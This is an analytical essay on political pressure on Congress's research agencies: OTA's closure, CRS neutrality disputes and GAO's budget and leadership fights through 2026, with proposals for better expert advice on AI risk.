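Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members wanted scientific advice that didn't come from the president's agencies. OTA produced about 750 studies and other papers, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service history updated in 2020. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, contrasted OTA's work with that of the National Academies, whose experts generally try to agree on what Congress should do. He argued that many members would rather have a trustworthy account of their options, which is roughly what GAO's technology assessments offer now.

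OTA's most disputed work concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defense program and Los Alamos National Laboratory also questioned the accuracy of an OTA study of the plan. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the study. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it, though Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defense. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Representative Rush Holt later denied that OTA had been biased. In his view, its analysts saw that the shield wouldn't perform as promised and reported that.

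The CRS history describes this dispute much as CRS describes disputes about AI. It quotes Heritage and Helms on one side and Holt on the other, but doesn't say whether OTA was biased or had reached a conclusion about the technology that was correct but unwelcome to the administration's supporters.

When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they wanted to shrink the government, and OTA was a small, easy target. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that CRS could probably take over many of its duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an analysis written while OTA was under threat. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee on legislative spending, said that OTA had "done a good job" but duplicated the work of CRS and GAO.

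Some members tried to save part of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving its functions to CRS, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. Senate appropriators objected that a merger would "substantially harm" CRS, and it never happened. OTA closed on September 29, 1995, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*.

The missile defense study probably didn't cause OTA's closing by itself. Heritage had attacked the study 11 years earlier, and the main argument in 1995 was about duplication and cost. Critics also complained that OTA's reports arrived too late to be useful. But OTA had been accused of bias even though it offered options instead of recommendations, and those charges may have left it with fewer defenders when Congress wanted to save money. A 2004 *New Atlantis* article that CRS quotes said the belief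 that OTA was biased was the most significant reason Republicans opposed bringing it back.

### Louis Fisher and the neutrality rule

In January 2004, CRS director Daniel Mulhollan told staff to avoid even the appearance of an agenda. Louis Fisher, the CRS specialist on the separation of powers, was among the analysts who objected. He agreed that the work had to be nonpartisan, but wrote in a memo quoted by FAS that if managers emphasized neutrality and balance, there would be "little room for careful, expert analysis". He said the criticism he heard most, from both Congress and staff, was that CRS reports rambled and reached no conclusion.

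The dispute became public two years later. Fisher told a reporter that whistleblowers had been worse off since the September 11 attacks because Congress and the courts deferred too much to the executive branch. Government Executive's *Muzzling a Researcher* (2006) quotes him as saying that officials could do "really awful things" without facing consequences. His supervisor, Robert Dilger, sent him a memo accusing him of "a lack of judgment". Fisher replied that the memo was "offensive, ill-conceived, uninformed" and asked for a new supervisor, according to History News Network's *Expert on Congress's Power Claims He Was Muzzled for Faulting Bush*.

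Mulhollan then ordered Fisher to apologize for a memo that called CRS's neutrality policy "incoherent". Fisher indicated that he wouldn't, according to a Roll Call article reproduced in the blog post *SOP* (2006). In *Problems at the CRS* (2015), Kevin Kosar, who worked at CRS at the time, recalled that someone in Congress had complained about the interview and that CRS eventually transferred Fisher to another part of the Library. Fisher told the Committee on House Administration in 2019 that he had worked at the Law Library from 2006 to 2010.

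Most of this account comes from Fisher and people who sympathized with him. Dilger called his memo an internal matter, and the Library declined to say whether it would stay in Fisher's file. In the Congressional Research Service's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2006*, Mulhollan described his role as strengthening the rigor of CRS research and ensuring "the absence of bias or partisanship". He evidently saw no conflict between rigor and neutrality.

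Fisher got into trouble for talking to a reporter and criticizing his managers, not for what he wrote in a CRS report. Morris Davis, a CRS division chief and former Guantánamo prosecutor, also got into trouble for what he said outside CRS reports. Mulhollan fired him in 2009 after he criticized military commissions in a newspaper article, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*. An analyst could conclude from both cases that speaking in public is dangerous, and still feel free to write a blunt report.

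CRS also stood by written work that angered a powerful member. In January 2006, while Fisher was arguing with his supervisor, the CRS analyst Alfred Cumming wrote a memo about the National Security Agency's surveillance program. The Bush administration had told only eight members of Congress about the program, and Cumming offered the hedged conclusion that limiting the briefings this way "would appear to be inconsistent with the law". Representative Pete Hoekstra, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, still accused CRS of bias and demanded action, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mau-Mauing the Congressional Research Service* (2006). Representative Jane Harman defended CRS, and it did not withdraw the memo.

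### The 2012 paper on tax rates

In September 2012 the CRS economist Thomas Hungerford published a paper on the top tax rates since 1945. He found no conclusive evidence that cutting those rates had affected economic growth, but the cuts appeared to be associated with a growing concentration of income at the top. According to the summary reproduced in *Taxes and the Economy* (2013), the top 0.1 percent of families received 4.2 percent of income in 1945 and 12.3 percent in 2007, though their share fell during the recession that followed.

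Republicans objected to the paper's conclusions and some of its tone, according to Government Executive's *CRS Works on Its Word Choice* (2012). The political news site IVN reported that CRS withdrew the paper over the objection of its own economics division while Hungerford was on vacation. Accounts differ on whether CRS withdrew it in September or October.

CRS reissued the paper in December with the same main conclusion. It explained its method more fully, acknowledged the other side's position more and toned down some of the language, according to Roll Call's *Both Sides Claim Victory in CRS Revision of Tax Report* (2012). The Senate Republicans who had complained most were fairly satisfied, and Democrats were pleased too. House Ways and Means Committee Democrats announced in *CRS Report Reconfirms* (2012) that CRS had stood by its finding.

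Some of the changes were probably improvements, since a good reviewer would ask an economist to explain the method whatever the paper found. But CRS could have added the explanation while leaving the original in circulation. Withdrawing the paper first gave the impression that senators could make an unwelcome finding disappear during an election campaign. Democrats and others reposted the paper, so Congress could still read it, though without CRS's backing.

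The withdrawal was unusual but had precedents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Some Comments on the “Withdrawal” of a CRS Report* mentions several other withdrawn reports, including one from 1993 on Iraq's nuclear program, although The New York Times reported that nobody could remember CRS withdrawing one before. A 2010 paper by Hungerford had cast doubt on the economic benefits of cutting capital gains taxes, but it drew no similar criticism from Senate Republicans, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Multiple CRS Reports Show Return to Clinton-Era Tax Rates for Rich*. The election may explain the difference. Analysts can't easily predict which conclusions will cause trouble, and that could make them cautious about all of them.

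### Pressure on GAO and the Library since 2025

GAO's recent trouble comes from its legal findings on federal spending. It has repeatedly accused the Trump administration of illegally withholding money that Congress had approved. In September 2026, it said the president's cancellation of $810 million was illegal. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that Russ Vought, the White House budget director, called GAO "hyper partisan".

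House Republicans have twice proposed deep cuts to GAO's budget. The amounts in the table are from MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget*, Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026), and Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026).

| Budget | Amount for GAO | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $811.9 million | Enacted |
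| 2026, House subcommittee | $415 million | Not enacted |
| 2026, final | $811.9 million | Enacted |
| 2027, House committee | $611.9 million | Awaiting a final agreement |
| 2027, Senate draft | $860 million | Awaiting a final agreement |

The full House Appropriations Committee backed the first GAO cut on a party-line vote of 34 to 28, according to Roll Call's *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025). Democrats called the cut politically motivated. Two weeks later, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 1 for a bill without it, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025).

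The House's 2027 bill would also stop GAO from suing over withheld money unless Congress passed a resolution allowing the lawsuit. Democrats on the committee tried to remove it and lost, 34 to 28, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The Senate draft doesn't include the restriction.

GAO also lacks a permanent head. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has led the agency since. By law, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties should recommend at least three candidates to the president. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reported that Republican leaders skipped that step. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the nomination, replied that the parties had submitted separate lists the last time. They had, but only after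 the commission interviewed about 20 candidates.

On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management, to lead GAO. Ueland would have to oversee an administration he had helped run. "I'm not here as a plant," he said (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). Senator John Curtis, a Republican who had worried that the choice was too partisan, later said he was convinced that Ueland would protect GAO's independence (Talking Points Memo, 2026, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*). By December 1 the committee had advanced the nomination, but Republican Senator Thom Tillis was keeping it out of a group vote (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*).

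CRS faces a different uncertainty because it is part of the Library of Congress. In May 2025 Trump removed the librarian, Carla Hayden, and named Todd Blanche, a Justice Department official, to replace her temporarily. The administration also tried to fire Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office. The Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay while she fights her dismissal, but it didn't decide whether a president can remove Library officials, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026).

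The month after Hayden's removal, a House subcommittee proposed cutting the Library's budget by about 10 percent. The subcommittee's chairman, David Valadao, said Congress should lead by example in reducing spending. Adriano Espaillat, the senior Democrat, said the Library was being punished because staff had kept Justice Department officials out of the copyright offices, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025).

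Nobody has documented any effect of these disputes on what GAO or CRS writes about AI. GAO published its covert test of AI platforms and its critical audit of the Pentagon's AI program in 2026, while its budget and leadership were in doubt. Managers may have steered other teams toward safer subjects, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### Does neutrality protect the agencies?

CRS needs money from whichever party controls Congress and wants questions from both parties. Defenders of strict neutrality can point out that CRS has survived since 1914, while OTA lasted 23 years, and that GAO's blunt legal findings led one party to try to cut GAO's budget almost in half. If members see CRS as partisan, one side may stop asking it questions, and even its best analysis would then reach only people who already agree.

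Former CRS analysts reply that a service can keep its readers while telling them little. Kosar wrote for the R Street Institute that managers fear budget cuts while analysts want to give Congress objective analysis. He had signed a critics' memo warning of "a slow slide into irrelevance". CRS's heavy workload suggests it is still relevant, though it doesn't show how much congressional offices value the analysis. The critics have a better argument about content, since an aide who reads that "some researchers" fear an AI catastrophe still has to find out how many do.

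These cases give analysts more reason to stay neutral about policy than about facts. CRS kept the tax paper's conclusion, and most of the Republicans who had complained accepted the new version once CRS had explained the method and softened the tone. CRS's surveillance memo was attacked despite its cautious wording. GAO hasn't yet lost money for its bluntness, because the Senate rejected the first cut. These are only a few cases, and a more hostile Congress could punish plain findings much more severely.

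AI may also be a safer subject for plain writing than taxes or presidential power. Congress already has bipartisan bills on severe AI risk, so neither party has an obvious reason to treat a survey of AI researchers as an attack. That could change if one party campaigns on regulating AI and the other on leaving it alone. CRS would be in a stronger position then if it already had a consistent way of reporting expert opinion.

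### Proposed remedies

Congress could revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) without a new authorizing law, because it defunded the office in 1995 but never repealed the statute that created it. Congress would have to provide funds and reappoint OTA's oversight board and advisory council. The House approved $6 million for this in its 2020 spending bill, but the final law included no money for it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* argues for reviving the office.

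The oversight board could be the most useful part of OTA. It had members from both parties and both chambers, and Heritage's strongest complaints in 1984 were about studies the board hadn't requested or reviewed. If Republicans and Democrats had jointly asked OTA how likely people were to lose control of AI, they would find it harder to dismiss the question as partisan, though they could still reject the answer.

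Speed would be a bigger problem. OTA's reports could take 18 months or more, according to participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University. An AI report that took that long could describe models that companies had already replaced several times. The duplication argument is also stronger now than it was in 1995, when Senator Daniel Inouye could object that GAO employed "auditors and accountants, not scientists". GAO now has a science team, which it planned in 2019 to expand to as many as 140 people.

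The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies government, proposed strengthening GAO and CRS instead of reviving OTA, an option it didn't evaluate. Michael McCord, a member of its study panel, testified at the hearing published as the House Science Committee's *Experts Needed* (2019). He noted that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive OTA and questioned whether Congress would keep supporting a new one. Supporters of reviving OTA have recognized this difficulty too. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), a Harvard paper, includes a chapter on building a political foundation for science advice.

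Weight-of-evidence statements would be cheaper and quicker, because CRS and GAO could adopt them without a new agency. Experiments suggest that such statements help readers judge expert opinion, though only partly. But critics could accuse analysts of choosing whichever survey supports their own opinion. CRS could reduce this risk by publishing its rules for choosing surveys in advance and applying them to every subject. It could also print each survey's response rate and exact question from the start, rather than adding an explanation after a senator complains, as it did with the tax paper.

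A survey could not show whether the worried researchers are right. On narrower questions, such as whether a model's safeguards work, further GAO tests would help Congress more than another poll.

Many congressional offices also have nobody who can judge a technical report, a problem that a joint committee on AI with its own technical staff would address. The National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. It recommended a congressional science adviser to help committees hire experts, but Congress could also place some of those experts on the joint committee's staff.

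Such staff could recommend policies, which CRS analysts can't do. Because they would answer to the members who hired them, the other party might distrust their advice, and the committee would still need CRS and GAO for facts both sides accept. But they would be less likely to accept vague wording. If a CRS briefing said "some researchers argue", a staff member who knew the 2023 survey of AI researchers could call the analyst and ask how many researchers held that view.
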